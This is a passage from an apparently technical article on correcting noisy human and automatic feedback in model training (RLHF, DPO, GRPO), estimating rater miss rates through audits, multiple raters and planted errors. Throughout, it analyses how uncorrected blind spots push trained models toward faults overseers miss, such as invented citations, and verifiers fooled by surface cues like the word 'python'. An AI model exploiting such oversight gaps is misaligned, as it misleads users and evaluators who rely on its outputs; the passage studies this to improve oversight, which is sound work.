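The constant a cancels, and the denominator is positive whenever the corrections are usable. The difference therefore has the same sign before and after correction, so the output that raters flag more often still looks worse. Capping the estimates at 0 and 1 can produce ties but no reversals. This holds for any two constants that add up to less than 1, so measuring the average more accurately can't reverse the order either.

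For example, the borderline answer from the discussion of ranking had a 50% chance of being bad and a 48.5% chance of being flagged. Its corrected estimate is 0.65, while the estimate for an invented citation that is certainly bad is 0.11. The outputs with a corrected estimate above one half are exactly those with more than a 38% chance of being flagged, so developers who block them could make the same decisions without the correction by using 38% as the cut-off.

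In reinforcement learning, the correction multiplies every difference in average reward by 1/0.7175, or 1.39. If the reward is 1 minus the estimated badness, the gap between a good output and an invented citation grows from 0.08 to 0.11. This is a small improvement, since the gap should be 1. But the gap between an invented citation and a rude output, which should be zero, grows from 0.85 to 1.18. With a drift penalty of β = 0.5, uncorrected rewards multiply the ideal model's odds of writing an invented citation instead of a rude answer by 5.5, while corrected rewards multiply them by 10.7.

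This is again equivalent to weakening the drift penalty. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) describes the correction by Cai and colleagues as "effectively a change in learning rate".

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, removes even the rescaling. It samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If raters accept three of four answers, the uncorrected rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the corrected rewards are 1.03, 1.03, 1.03 and −0.37. Both sets become 0.58 for each accepted answer and −1.73 for the rejected one. Cai and colleagues point out this equivalence and avoid it by feeding the corrected values directly into the update, with a fixed scale instead of the group's standard deviation. The correction then still affects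 the size of the update, but the average reward ranks outputs as before.

### When most raters pick the worse answer

Using an average error rate can do more harm with comparisons, because raters who miss a fault may prefer the faulty answer. Suppose 10% of comparisons pair a sound answer with one that has an invented citation, and raters pick the answer with the invented citation 60% of the time because it looks better sourced. In the other 90%, they pick the wrong answer 5% of the time. For simplicity, assume a fully informed judge would always pick the better answer.

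The average flip rate is 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.105. This rate would not worry a developer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which recommends robust DPO for noisy preferences, says that most real annotation noise falls between 5% and 20%.

If q is now the share of comparisons in which raters pick the better answer, robust DPO fits the preference

(q − ε)/(1 − 2ε)

For pairs with an invented citation, the correction gives (0.40 − 0.105)/0.79, or about 0.37. The true value is 1, so this is further from the truth than the raters' uncorrected 0.40. For the other pairs it gives 1.07, which no finite difference in scores can produce. The average over all pairs is exactly 1, as it should be, but the correction divides it wrongly between the two kinds of pair, as it did for flags.

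Subtracting one half from the corrected preference shows why:

(q − ε)/(1 − 2ε) − 1/2 = (q − 1/2)/(1 − 2ε)

When the flip rate ε is below one half, 1 − 2ε is positive and at most 1, so the correction moves every preference further from one half without changing which side it is on. This helps where most raters are right. If raters had picked the invented citation only 40% of the time, the average flip rate would be 8.5% and the correction would raise the preference for the sound answer from 0.60 to 0.62. If they had been evenly split, the correction would have changed nothing.

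The move from 0.40 to 0.37 matters more than its size suggests because training acts on score gaps. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) derives that the gap plain DPO learns is the log-odds of the recorded preference. A preference of 0.40 corresponds to a gap of −0.41, and 0.37 to −0.52. With β = 0.5, plain DPO multiplies the ideal model's odds of writing the invented citation over the sound answer by 2.25, and robust DPO by 2.8.

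The correction works with the true flip rate for these pairs, 60%: (0.40 − 0.60)/(1 − 1.20) = 1. The negative denominator reverses the recorded choice, as in flipping-aware DPO. Gupta and Joshi describe an analysis in which the sign of 1 − m − a determines whether a model trained on random verifier errors improves or collapses. For comparisons, the same quantity is 1 − 2ε, which is 0.79 on average but −0.20 for the pairs with an invented citation.

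### The bias that remains

Cai and colleagues give an expression for what a constant correction leaves behind when errors depend on more than whether an answer is right. Write G for the change to the model's parameters that would make a sampled answer more likely, w for the weight that training gives this change, and R* for the answer's true reward. Then

E[wG | R*] = E[w | R*] × E[G | R*] + Cov(w, G | R*)

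where E stands for an average and the vertical bar means "among answers with the same true reward". The corrections take care of the first term, the average weight times the average direction. The second term is the covariance between weight and direction. It is zero if raters are equally likely to miss every bad output. If they miss some kinds more than others, the missed kinds get higher weights, and the covariance is a push towards whatever those outputs have in common.

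The running example shows where the push leads. Let w be 1 for an unflagged output and 0 for a flagged one. Three-quarters of the bad outputs are rude, with an average weight of 0.05, and one-quarter contain invented citations, with an average weight of 0.90. The average over all bad outputs is 0.2625. If G_rude and G_cit are the average directions for the two kinds, the covariance is

0.75 × (0.05 − 0.2625) × G_rude + 0.25 × (0.90 − 0.2625) × G_cit

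which comes to 0.16 × (G_cit − G_rude). This is a push away from rude answers and an equally strong push towards invented citations, and nothing in it refers to good answers. The backward correction divides it by 0.7175, which increases it to 0.22.

Cai and colleagues suggest looking for superficial cues that predict the verifier's decisions and also affect how likely the model is to write an answer. If there are strong ones, they advise developers to make the verifier harder to fool or to let the error rates vary with the output. For raters, one such cue could be whether an answer includes references. But the covariance is calculated among outputs with the same true label, so checking whether references predict flags isn't enough to measure it. Answers with references might get fewer flags because more of them are good.

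### A separate rate for each kind

As with rates that vary by output, giving each kind of output its own error rate corrects the estimates to 1 for both rude outputs and invented citations. Developers don't know which citations are invented, so they have to apply the rates for invented citations to every answer with references.

*Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) applies the same idea to labels that are less reliable for some groups than for others, giving each group its own version of the unbiased loss. Correcting with separate rates can also still have an effect after GRPO's normalisation if some answers to a prompt have references and others don't, because the correction then no longer multiplies all their rewards by the same number.

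The drawback is that each flag on an answer with references raises the estimated number of invented citations by 1/0.08, or 12.5. Suppose 200 of the good outputs have genuine references and none of the rude outputs do. The estimate of invented citations is 100 on average, but random variation in the flags typically moves it by about 45. Using the average rate gives a much steadier estimate of 11, give or take 5.

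The amount of data determines which estimate is closer to the truth. With 1,000 outputs, the average rate gives an error of 89, compared with 45 for the other estimate. With fewer than about 250 outputs, 25 of which have invented citations, the average rate is typically closer, despite its bias. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) proves a similar result about how often an example appears in the training data. Loss correction very probably helps on an example that appears many times, but if the example appears only a few times, there is a real chance that correction leads to more errors than memorising the noisy labels would.

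Developers also have to split the outputs by the right feature. Suppose they split by length instead of references, and long answers contain 80 of the invented citations and 100 of the rude outputs. The average miss rate is then 43% for long answers and 13% for short ones. If developers correct each group with its own average, an invented citation counts as 0.14 bad outputs in a long answer and 0.09 in a short one, or about 0.13 overall, compared with 0.11 under a single rate. Each long rude answer now counts as 1.68 bad outputs. Length predicts misses here only because it is loosely related to what raters fail to check. Within each group, the correction still treats most of the missed outputs as rude.

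### What experiments with uneven errors show

Researchers rarely test what happens when errors fall on one kind of output. *PLC-DPO* (2026), a recent method for noisy preferences, outperforms its competitors at every noise level in its main robustness test, but that test swaps the two answers with the same probability for every pair. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) criticizes robustness studies of automatic verifiers for modeling errors as random, when the errors of deployed verifiers are persistent and tied to particular tasks. In one case that Gupta and Joshi report, a verifier rejected 49% of the right answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest, so a single average would not describe either group.

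Cai and colleagues tested uneven errors by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics problems and making the chance of rejecting a right answer depend on its format. The chance was 5% for standard formats and 45% for risky ones, such as decimals or answers without the expected box. The table shows the average percentage of problems solved on six benchmarks.

| Training | One attempt | Eight attempts |
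|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3 | 39.7 |
| Uncorrected rewards | 17.6 | 35.4 |
| Backward correction | 31.2 | 43.0 |
| Forward correction | 31.9 | 43.6 |

These large gains show that a constant-rate correction can work well even when the rates aren't constant. But only the false-flag rate varied, while the miss rate, the chance of accepting a wrong answer, was 20% for every format. With errors like these, training after the correction still pushes the model towards right answers in standard formats, which does no harm. A model that learns to put its answers in a box also avoids most of the false rejections. If raters miss invented citations, the remaining push is towards bad answers that contain them.

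Some of the gain may also have nothing to do with error rates, because the corrected runs, unlike the uncorrected ones, skipped the normalisation that ordinary GRPO applies. Rescaling the average reward seems unlikely to turn a loss of 2.7 points into a gain of 11 on its own.

The tests in which Cai and colleagues gave their corrections wrong error rates are no more informative about blind spots. In each test, both the assumed and the true rates were constants, so every combination ranked the answers correctly on average. The assumed miss rate was also never off by more than 10 percentage points, whereas in the running example the average understates the miss rate for invented citations by 64 points.

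To compare the two directions of error, Egashira and colleagues trained two models to add and subtract decimal numbers, using a perfect verifier to which they added chosen errors. When the verifier rejected right answers in a common format, training was slower but ended at about the same accuracy. Moderate random noise had the same effect. When the verifier accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, accuracy levelled off too low. When it accepted any answer containing the word "python", one model solved only 0.6% of problems, compared with 85.6% with a perfect verifier, according to Gupta and Joshi's figures.

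The average error rate didn't predict these outcomes. Accuracy could collapse even when the verifier accepted very few wrong answers at the start of training. In another test, a verifier with asymmetric errors around the right answer made accuracy collapse, while its symmetric counterpart, which had a higher error rate, only made accuracy level off. Egashira and colleagues didn't apply a correction in these experiments, but a constant correction would have needed those same average error rates.

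Even when errors are random, misses seem to do more harm than false flags. Gupta and Joshi cite a code generation experiment in which 1 − m − a was 0.3 in two runs. The model scored 16.0 when most errors were false flags and 14.6 when most were misses. With no errors, it scored 20.8.

### Uneven errors in comparisons

The closest evidence on comparison labels comes from simulated robots. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained them to walk or run using comparisons between short clips of their movement. A program picked the clip with the higher true reward, and the researchers reversed 10% to 40% of its choices, either at random or in a pattern. They trained mainly with RIME, which filters out labels that clash with the reward model's predictions and reverses some of them.

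The table gives the average final reward over five runs with 40% of the labels reversed. HalfCheetah and Walker are two of the simulated robots. The last column shows results for PEBBLE, a method without a filter.

| Which comparisons had reversed labels | HalfCheetah, RIME | Walker, RIME | HalfCheetah, PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ones | 308.5 | 119.7 | 233.8 |
| Those between similar clips | 270.3 | 359.9 | 231.0 |
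| Those the reward model found close | 2.2 | 113.4 | 188.3 |
| A mixture of similar and close | 0.04 | 170.4 | 280.1 |

With the same share of wrong labels, the HalfCheetah robot learned to run fairly well or learned nothing, depending on which labels were wrong. Across three robots, four noise levels and eight patterns, patterned errors led to a lower reward than random ones in 65 of 96 cases. Walker, however, did better with the mixture than with random errors. Results varied a lot between runs, so the individual figures are rough.

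The filter probably caused HalfCheetah's collapse, since without it the same pattern of errors did no more harm than random errors. RIME looks for labels that contradict the reward model's confident predictions, and the model's predictions on close comparisons aren't confident. Because RIME filters labels and doesn't invert a noise matrix, the experiment doesn't directly test correcting with an average rate. The errors were also less serious than a blind spot that leads raters to choose an invented citation over an honest answer. Li and colleagues note that choosing the wrong one of two similar clips usually does little damage, because their rewards are similar too.

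They found an even clearer example of harmless errors when an AI model that can read images made the comparisons. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, the model got 45.8% of comparisons wrong, mostly between nearly identical images. Training on its choices gave a final reward of −201, while random errors at the same rate gave −2,237. A good reward is zero or slightly below. But a larger model that got only 7% wrong led to a reward of −158, worse than the −22 from random errors at the same rate. That result appears to come from a single run.

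Li and colleagues also tried using information about which comparisons were most likely to be wrong. On Walker, where errors were concentrated on similar clips, they dropped the most similar pairs, up to the known share of wrong labels. This consistently beat RIME alone. When 30% or 40% of labels were wrong, even dropping half of all comparisons helped. Developers could do the same with invented citations by dropping every comparison that involves references. Raters' labels would then no longer train the model to prefer invented citations, but they wouldn't train it to avoid them either.

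## Whether the miss rate can be measured

Every correction for a blind spot needs to know how often raters miss that kind of bad output. Ordinary flags don't supply this miss rate, because a common fault that raters rarely notice can produce the same flags as a rare fault that they always notice. *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* (Liu, Cheng and Zhang, 2022) gives an example that applies to an output raters flag 70% of the time. The output may be certainly bad, with a miss rate of 30%. Or it may have a 70% chance of being bad, with a miss rate of 10% and a false-flag rate of 23.3%. The rates in this example are not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited flags would not determine them.

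Developers therefore need an assumption or outside information. They can look for outputs whose true label is certain, ask several raters about each output, have experts audit a sample, or plant errors of their own.

### Outputs whose true label is certain

An anchor point is an output whose true label is certain. Raters flag a bad anchor point with probability 1 − m, where m is the miss rate, and a good one with probability a, the false-flag rate. A developer with one anchor point of each type can calculate both rates from the flag probabilities a model predicts for those two outputs.

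Developers usually have to find the anchors in the noisy data. Li, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Provably End-to-end Label-noise Learning without Anchor Points*, describe the usual estimator, which for flags works like this:

1. Train a model on the recorded labels to predict the chance that raters flag each output.
2. Assume that the output with the highest predicted chance is certainly bad, and that the one with the lowest is certainly good.
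3. Set 1 − m to the highest chance and a to the lowest.

In the running example, rude outputs have the highest chance of being labeled bad, 95%, so the estimator gives a miss rate of 5%. That is right for rudeness, but the average miss rate over all bad outputs is 26.25%, and the rate for invented citations is 90%. With m = 5%, the corrected count is 309 bad outputs instead of the true 400. The search always finds its bad anchor among the faults that raters catch best, so the estimate is too low for every other fault.

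Giving invented citations their own label helps only if a model can recognise some of them with certainty. Suppose 300 answers have references, and the model can't distinguish the 100 with invented references from the 200 with genuine ones. Raters apply the "invented citation" label to 10% of the 100 and 1% of the 200, so the model predicts a 4% chance of that label for each of the 300 answers. The estimator treats one of these answers as if it were certain to contain an invented citation, and so estimates that raters catch 4% of invented citations when they actually catch 10%.

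If raters never notice the fault, there is no anchor to find. Any "invented citation" labels are accidents, so the output with the highest predicted chance of that label has it by luck. The model also predicts a high chance that answers with invented citations are good, so the search for a certainly good output may well return one of them.

Li, Liu and colleagues proposed VolMinNet, which needs no anchors. It trains a classifier and a noise transition matrix together, and among the matrices that fit the recorded labels it favours the one whose rows enclose the smallest volume. They prove that this finds the true matrix if the outputs' true label probabilities are spread widely enough, a weaker condition than having anchors. With only two labels, however, the volume is 1 − m − a, the distance between the flag rates a and 1 − m. In the running example, the shortest interval containing every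 flag rate goes from 0.02 to 0.95, which again gives a miss rate of 5%.

VolMinNet also assumes that the correct label is the one most likely to be recorded, and it builds this assumption into the matrix. Its estimate of the chance that an invented citation is recorded as good therefore always stays below 50%, even if the true chance is 90%.

### Several raters for each output

Asking more people provides new information even when the true label is unknown. Liu and colleagues show that if raters err independently and at the same rates given the true label, three labels for the same output are enough to identify the matrix, and fewer are not.

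Flags require three raters because there are three unknowns: the share of bad outputs, the miss rate and the false-flag rate. One rater supplies one number, the share of outputs flagged. Two raters supply two, the share that both flag and the share that exactly one flags. Three raters supply three. In the table, two different sets of rates produce the same results with two raters but different results with three.

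| | Explanation 1 | Explanation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of bad outputs | 40% | 30% |
| Miss rate | 25% | 13.9% |
| False-flag rate | 0% | 5.9% |
| Both of two raters flag | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Exactly one of two raters flags | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| All of three raters flag | 16.9% | 19.2% |

There is always a second solution with "good" and "bad" swapped, but assuming m + a < 1 rules it out.

The raters' labels also have to be informative. *Instant* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2023) defines this as the matrix having full rank, which for flags means that its two rows differ. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2023) instead requires 2C − 1 labels per output for C classes, which is three for flags and five for the three-label table. It presents this requirement as free of any condition on how informative the labels are. But if raters treat invented citations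 exactly like good answers, their labels can't distinguish the two classes, however many raters there are.

Both true labels, good and bad, must also be possible for the outputs in question. An answer with an invented citation is always bad. A thousand raters could establish that it has a 10% chance of being flagged, but their flags alone couldn't establish whether that 10% is 1 − m, the chance of flagging a bad output, or a, the chance of flagging a good one. Developers therefore have to pool many outputs, some good and some bad, and assume that all the bad ones have the same miss rate.

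Extra labels are expensive. Nguyen and colleagues suggest generating them from the labels of similar examples, but this would work badly for errors that raters systematically miss. The outputs most similar to an answer with an invented citation are other answers with citations, and raters didn't check those citations either.

### How a shared gap looks like accuracy

Suppose three raters judge each of the 1,000 outputs in the running example. Their mistakes are independent, but none of them usually checks references, so each flags 95% of rude outputs, 10% of invented citations and 2% of good outputs. The table shows the expected number of outputs flagged by zero, one, two or all three raters.

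| True kind | No flags | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 564.7 | 34.6 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Rude | 0.0 | 2.1 | 40.6 | 257.2 |
| Invented citations | 72.9 | 24.3 | 2.7 | 0.1 |
| Total | 637.7 | 61.0 | 44.0 | 257.3 |

Developers see only the bottom row. Solving the three equations for that row gives 30.2% bad outputs, a miss rate of 5.2% and a false-flag rate of 3.0%. The true share of bad outputs is 40%, and the true average miss rate is 26.25%. Developers can't detect the error from the fit, because the estimated rates reproduce the totals exactly. The method in effect counts the invented citations as good outputs and the few flags on them as false flags.

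In *When Annotators Disagree*, Bucarelli, Purificato and colleagues estimate the matrix from agreement between raters. They assume that raters err independently, that they all have the same symmetric matrix, that they label each class correctly more than half the time, and that developers know how common each class is. Under these assumptions, two raters with error rate e choosing between two labels agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². Any two of these raters agree on 93% of outputs, which would imply an error rate of 3.6%, but they are actually wrong about 11.7% of outputs. The symmetry assumption (m = a) also doesn't fit missed flags.

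Adding raters helps a little. With five raters, the flag totals would in principle reveal a separate group of 100 outputs that each have a 10% chance of a flag. Developers would still have to find out whether these are bad outputs that raters mostly miss or good ones that often look suspicious.

Modeling the dependence between raters is possible, but every dependence adds an unknown. *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2023) proves a related result for images with several labels, such as "fish" and "water". Three noisy labels are enough to identify the matrix of error rates for one of them if and only if the other two are independent given its true value. Two labels are enough when the relationship between one noisy label and the true value of the other is already known.

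Something similar holds for raters. If experts check every flag and remove the false ones, only the number of bad outputs and the miss rate are unknown, and two independent raters are enough to estimate both. Suppose each rater correctly flags 10 invented citations, and only one citation appears in both sets. The estimated total is 10 × 10/1 = 100. But if some invented citations are obvious, such as those to a journal that doesn't exist, both raters will tend to catch the same ones, and the estimate will be too low. With eight in common, it is 10 × 10/8, or about 13.

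### How often raters and AI judges err together

Evidence on whether people make the same mistakes is thin. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, compared people with AI judges on three datasets that each have 100 human labels per item. The items ask how two statements relate, or which of two explanations fits a story better. To express how much judges duplicate one another, Kohli used the effective number of votes,

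n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten human labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16.

This makes people look fairly independent, but the measurement can't detect a blind spot they all share. Kohli took the majority of the 100 labels as the truth, so a mistake that most people make counts as the right answer. The human figures also come from labels drawn at random from each item's pool, which treats annotators as interchangeable instead of following particular people across items.

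AI judges err together much more. Kohli's nine models from seven families provided only as much information as 2.2 independent votes on the main dataset. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Their unanimous answers were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with an expected 0.02%. Their shared errors also tended in one direction. In about half of the cases that all nine got wrong, they wrongly reported a contradiction, although only 16.5% of the items contained one.

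Kohli also tried the Dawid–Skene method, a standard way of estimating each judge's error rates from all the judges' answers without knowing the correct ones. It scored 70.7% on the main dataset, slightly below the 72.0% of a majority vote. Its best result, on another dataset, closed about a tenth of the gap between the majority vote and what independent judges would achieve. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more similar.

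Studies disagree about how much it helps to choose models from different companies. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to validate labels for online shopping, found an average error correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them. The whole panel was worth about 2.6 independent votes. In Kohli's panel, models from the same family were only slightly more alike than models from different families, and the three most similar pairs each combined models from different families.

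More capable judges may share more of their remaining errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on a benchmark of comparisons with known answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The agreement formula above would put their error rate at just over 3% when it is actually about 8%.

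Some of those joint errors may come from mistakes in the benchmark's answer key, since accurate judges will all disagree with a wrong label. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing up to 10% of the reference labels barely affected the correlation among ten weaker judges. Mistakes in the key would matter more for judges that are nearly always right.

Mixing strong and weak models produces more independent errors. The correlation between frontier judges and small open-weight ones was only 0.07, and adding five small models to six frontier ones raised the panel's effective number of votes from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority vote of the three frontier judges was more accurate than that of the mixed panel, at 93.3% against 91.5%.

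A low correlation doesn't prove that majority decisions are reliable either. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in a small group of judges, the measured correlation can fall while majority decisions become less reliable. They recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate accuracy and find shared mistakes.

### Auditing a random sample

Developers can measure the miss rate directly by auditing a sample of outputs. Experts or reliable checks determine the true labels, and developers count how many of the bad outputs raters missed. This works for any miss rate and doesn't require raters to be independent, but it is hard to find enough examples of the kind of bad output that raters miss.

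Suppose a fault occurs in 1% of outputs and raters miss it 90% of the time. A random audit of 1,000 outputs will contain about 10 with the fault. The standard error of the estimated miss rate is √(0.9 × 0.1/10), or about 0.095, so the developers know only that the rate is around 0.9 ± 0.095. For most purposes that would be good enough. But the correction divides by the catch rate, 1 − m, which could be anything from almost zero to about 0.2. With exactly 10 faulty outputs in the audit and no false flags, the possible results are:

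| Faulty outputs that raters flagged | Chance of this result | Estimated miss rate | Weight of each flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 100% | undefined |
| 1 | 39% | 90% | 10 |
| 2 | 19% | 80% | 5 |
| 3 or more | 7% | 70% or less | 3.3 or less |

More than a third of the time, the audit would suggest that raters never catch the fault and no correction is possible. About a quarter of the time, the correction would recover at most half of the faulty outputs.

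If raters miss a fraction m of faulty outputs and the audit contains n faulty outputs, the relative error of the weight is about √(m/((1 − m)n)). With m = 0.9 and n = 10, the error is about 95%. Reducing it to 20% takes 225 faulty outputs, which requires about 22,500 random audits if 1% of outputs are faulty. If raters miss 99% of the faults, the same 20% error requires about 250,000 audits.

Methods that estimate the whole matrix from trusted data have the same problem. Kye, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels by Efficient Transition Matrix Estimation*, use a small clean dataset to re-estimate the matrix at every step of training. Their bound on the chance that an entry is off by more than ε includes the term 2e^(−2ε²K), where K is the number of clean examples of each class in a batch. For an error of 0.1, this term is above 1 when K is 10, which makes the bound uninformative,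 and the term falls below 5% only when K reaches 185. They found that a small K didn't necessarily make the classifier worse, but they could choose equal numbers of clean images from every class, which is impossible for a kind of bad output until someone has found examples of it.

The method also uses a model's predicted labels for the clean examples. A model that can't distinguish invented citations from genuine ones would predict the average flag rate for every answer with references. If raters have judged the audited outputs, counting their actual flags avoids this error.

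Li, Wu and colleagues argue that, for models that label their own training data, the matrix is identifiable with more than three trusted examples per class. But identifiability means only that unlimited data would determine the matrix. If the true miss rate were 0.9, an estimate from three examples would have a standard error of 0.17.

### Auditing the labels most likely to be wrong

Random audits spend most of their effort on labels that are already right, so it is tempting to audit suspicious labels instead. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, do this for comparisons. Their method starts with preferences from a language model and brings in people as follows:

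1. Train a reward model on the language model's choices and rank all comparisons by how strongly the reward model agrees with the recorded choice.
2. Reverse the choices at the very bottom of the ranking, where the reward model strongly prefers the other answer, without asking anyone.
3. Ask people to judge the comparisons just above those.
4. Train a new reward model on the human judgements, repeated several times to give them more weight, together with the choices near the top of the ranking. Then repeat the process.

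On HH-RLHF, a dataset of dialogues, this raised the reward model's accuracy from 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels to 89.6%, using human judgements for 6% of the data. On TL;DR, a dataset of summaries, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human judgements for 7%. The resulting reward models were then used to relabel each dataset, and language models were trained on the relabelled data with DPO. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which a judge model preferred the trained model's output to the starting model's.

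| Source of the preferences | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o, with randomly chosen human labels | 52.5 | 59.8 |
| GPT-4o, with targeted human labels (RLTHF) | 58.1 | 62.3 |
| People only | 55.7 | 60.2 |

Targeted selection clearly worked better than random selection with the same number of human judgements. But the study uses the human labels in the datasets as the ground truth, so it shows that people can correct GPT-4o where it departs from their own preferences. It doesn't test whether anyone can correct a fault that people miss.

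For that purpose, the method directs checking to the wrong labels, as do the other methods that search for suspicious labels. If raters never check references, the labels favouring invented citations would rank near the top. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues have people look at less than 0.1% of the data from that region, mainly to confirm that the language model has understood the task. The few labels in which a rater preferred the honest answer would rank near the bottom, where the method might reverse them automatically.

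A targeted sample also gives a biased miss rate, because it contains too many of the errors that are easy to suspect. The standard remedy is to weight each audited output by one over its chance of selection. This works only if every output has a reasonable chance of being selected. If experts check one in a thousand of the labels that look safe, each error they find counts as a thousand, so finding one more or one fewer changes the estimate a lot. Even if they check 100 of those labels at random and all are correct, the error rate among them could still be as high as 3%.

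### When to use the audited labels directly

An audit that measures the miss rate also yields true labels, and developers could count bad outputs directly from those, which is often more accurate than correcting the raters' flags. The 10 faulty outputs in the audit of 1,000 imply that about 1% of all outputs have the fault, with a relative error of about 31%. Correcting the flags for the miss rate gives a relative error of 95%, even with unlimited flags, because more flags don't improve the estimate of m. For a rare fault, counting the audited cases is more accurate whenever raters miss more than half of the faulty outputs. If they miss only a quarter, the correction can reduce the error to 18%, so the flags are worth using.

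For training, how many ratings match one audited label depends on the raters' error rates. Suppose that a third of the 300 answers with references contain invented citations, and that the developers know both error rates exactly. They need about 31 ratings to estimate the share of bad answers as precisely as they could with one audited label. If a third of the answers in another group were rude, they would need only 1.15 ratings. Money for detecting invented citations is therefore better spent on expert checks, unless a check costs more than about 31 times as much as a rating. The advantage of checks is larger when the error rates are uncertain.

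Corrected ratings have the advantage of variety. They cover everything that users ask about, while a few hundred audited answers may cover only a few topics, and a large model can easily memorise a few hundred examples. However, Kohli cites a result from Dorner and colleagues that shows a limit on how much cheap labels can save in evaluation. If an AI judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of removing the judge's bias can reduce the need for true labels by more than half.

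### Planting errors

When a fault is rare, developers can produce examples themselves. They take good answers, replace real references with invented ones, mix these answers into the raters' usual work and count how many the raters flag. With 500 invented references and a true miss rate of 90%, the standard error is 0.013, and one standard error either way puts the weight of a flag between about 8.8 and 11.5. If the fault occurs in 1% of outputs, a random audit would need about 50,000 outputs to find 500 natural cases.

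The estimate is accurate only if raters miss planted errors about as often as natural ones. If they miss 80% of planted citations but 90% of natural ones, developers will give each flag a weight of 5 instead of 10, and the weighted flags will account for only half of the faulty answers. Language models invent references that sound plausible, so citations that a person makes up in a hurry may well be easier to spot. The estimate can also be too high. The contractors who planted bugs for CriticGPT deliberately kept difficult ones, which reviewers would probably miss more often than ordinary bugs.

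Raters may also behave differently if they know about the test. A rater who has heard that some references are false will start looking them up, so the measured miss rate will be lower than the actual miss rate in feedback collected earlier.

The main limitation of planting faults is that it measures misses only for the faults somebody thought to plant. A developer who plants insults, arithmetic mistakes and broken code might find that raters catch 95% of them, and conclude that the feedback is reliable. The result would be accurate for those three faults but would not show how often raters miss invented citations. A random audit can find a fault that nobody had in mind, provided the expert examines the whole answer and doesn't just work through a list.

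### Re-checking what a verifier accepts

Error rates drift during training, so developers who use an automatic verifier can keep re-checking some of its decisions throughout the run, as Cai and colleagues did with answers it rejected.

Suppose a verifier accepts 600 of 1,000 answers and rejects 400. Developers re-check 40 of the rejected answers and find that 10 are right, which suggests that the verifier wrongly rejected 100 in all. If every accepted answer is right, there are 700 right answers, and the false-flag rate is 100/700, or 14%.

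Developers can't measure the miss rate by re-checking rejections, because the verifier accepted the bad outputs it missed. If 60 of the 600 accepted answers are wrong, the false-flag rate hardly changes (it becomes 100/640, or 16%), but the miss rate is 60 out of 360 wrong answers, or 17%, rather than the zero it would be if all 600 were correct. To find these misses, developers have to re-check accepted answers, which with human raters means auditing the outputs nobody flagged.

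Finding the faults that raters missed takes more work than checking their flags, because most answers have no flag and most of those are fine. But auditing flagged and unflagged answers separately is more efficient than sampling from everything. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 answers have a fault, and raters flag 100 of these along with 1,980 good answers. Experts check all 2,080 flagged answers and a random 1,000 of the rest. They should find about nine faults among the unflagged answers they check, which implies that raters missed roughly 900, give or take 300. The estimate is then 10 faulty answers for each one correctly flagged, plus or minus 3. If the same 3,080 checks were spread randomly over all the answers, the margin on that estimate would be more than 5.

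As with AI critics, the second opinion has to come from a person or tool that doesn't tend to miss the same fault as the raters, or the estimated miss rate will be close to zero. For citations, a catalogue search would work. But if developers can afford to run the search on every answer, they no longer need to correct the raters' labels for that fault.

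## What a trained model does with bad outputs that nobody flagged

If developers can't measure how often raters miss one kind of bad output and leave the labels uncorrected, training can make that kind more common and harder to recognise. Other labelling errors may do less harm, because random errors tend to cancel out and a model that learns one wrong answer may not apply the mistake to anything else.

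### Scattered errors

Menon and colleagues' result for comparisons already supports the first reason, since the better output stays ahead when fewer than 50% of labels are flipped. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) measured how many flipped labels a reward model can tolerate, after testing how firmly people hold the preferences they record. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI answers and explained some of their choices. For four of the pairs, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. In 91% of these cases, they did not object, an effect psychologists call choice blindness. One participant praised the swapped answer as specific and accurate, although it contained factual errors.

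The 91% figure suggests that many recorded preferences are weak. It is not an error rate for labels, because real labelling systems don't swap people's choices, and the participants couldn't see the two answers side by side when they explained themselves.

Wu trained reward models on 160,800 comparisons from HH-RLHF after reversing some of the labels at random. Wu then measured the average score gap between the preferred answer and the other one on test comparisons with unaltered labels. The gap halved when 16.3% of the training labels were reversed for DeBERTa, a model with 86 million parameters, and when 32.6% were reversed for Gemma-2-2B, which has two billion. DeBERTa's accuracy, the share of test pairs it ranked correctly, fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30%.

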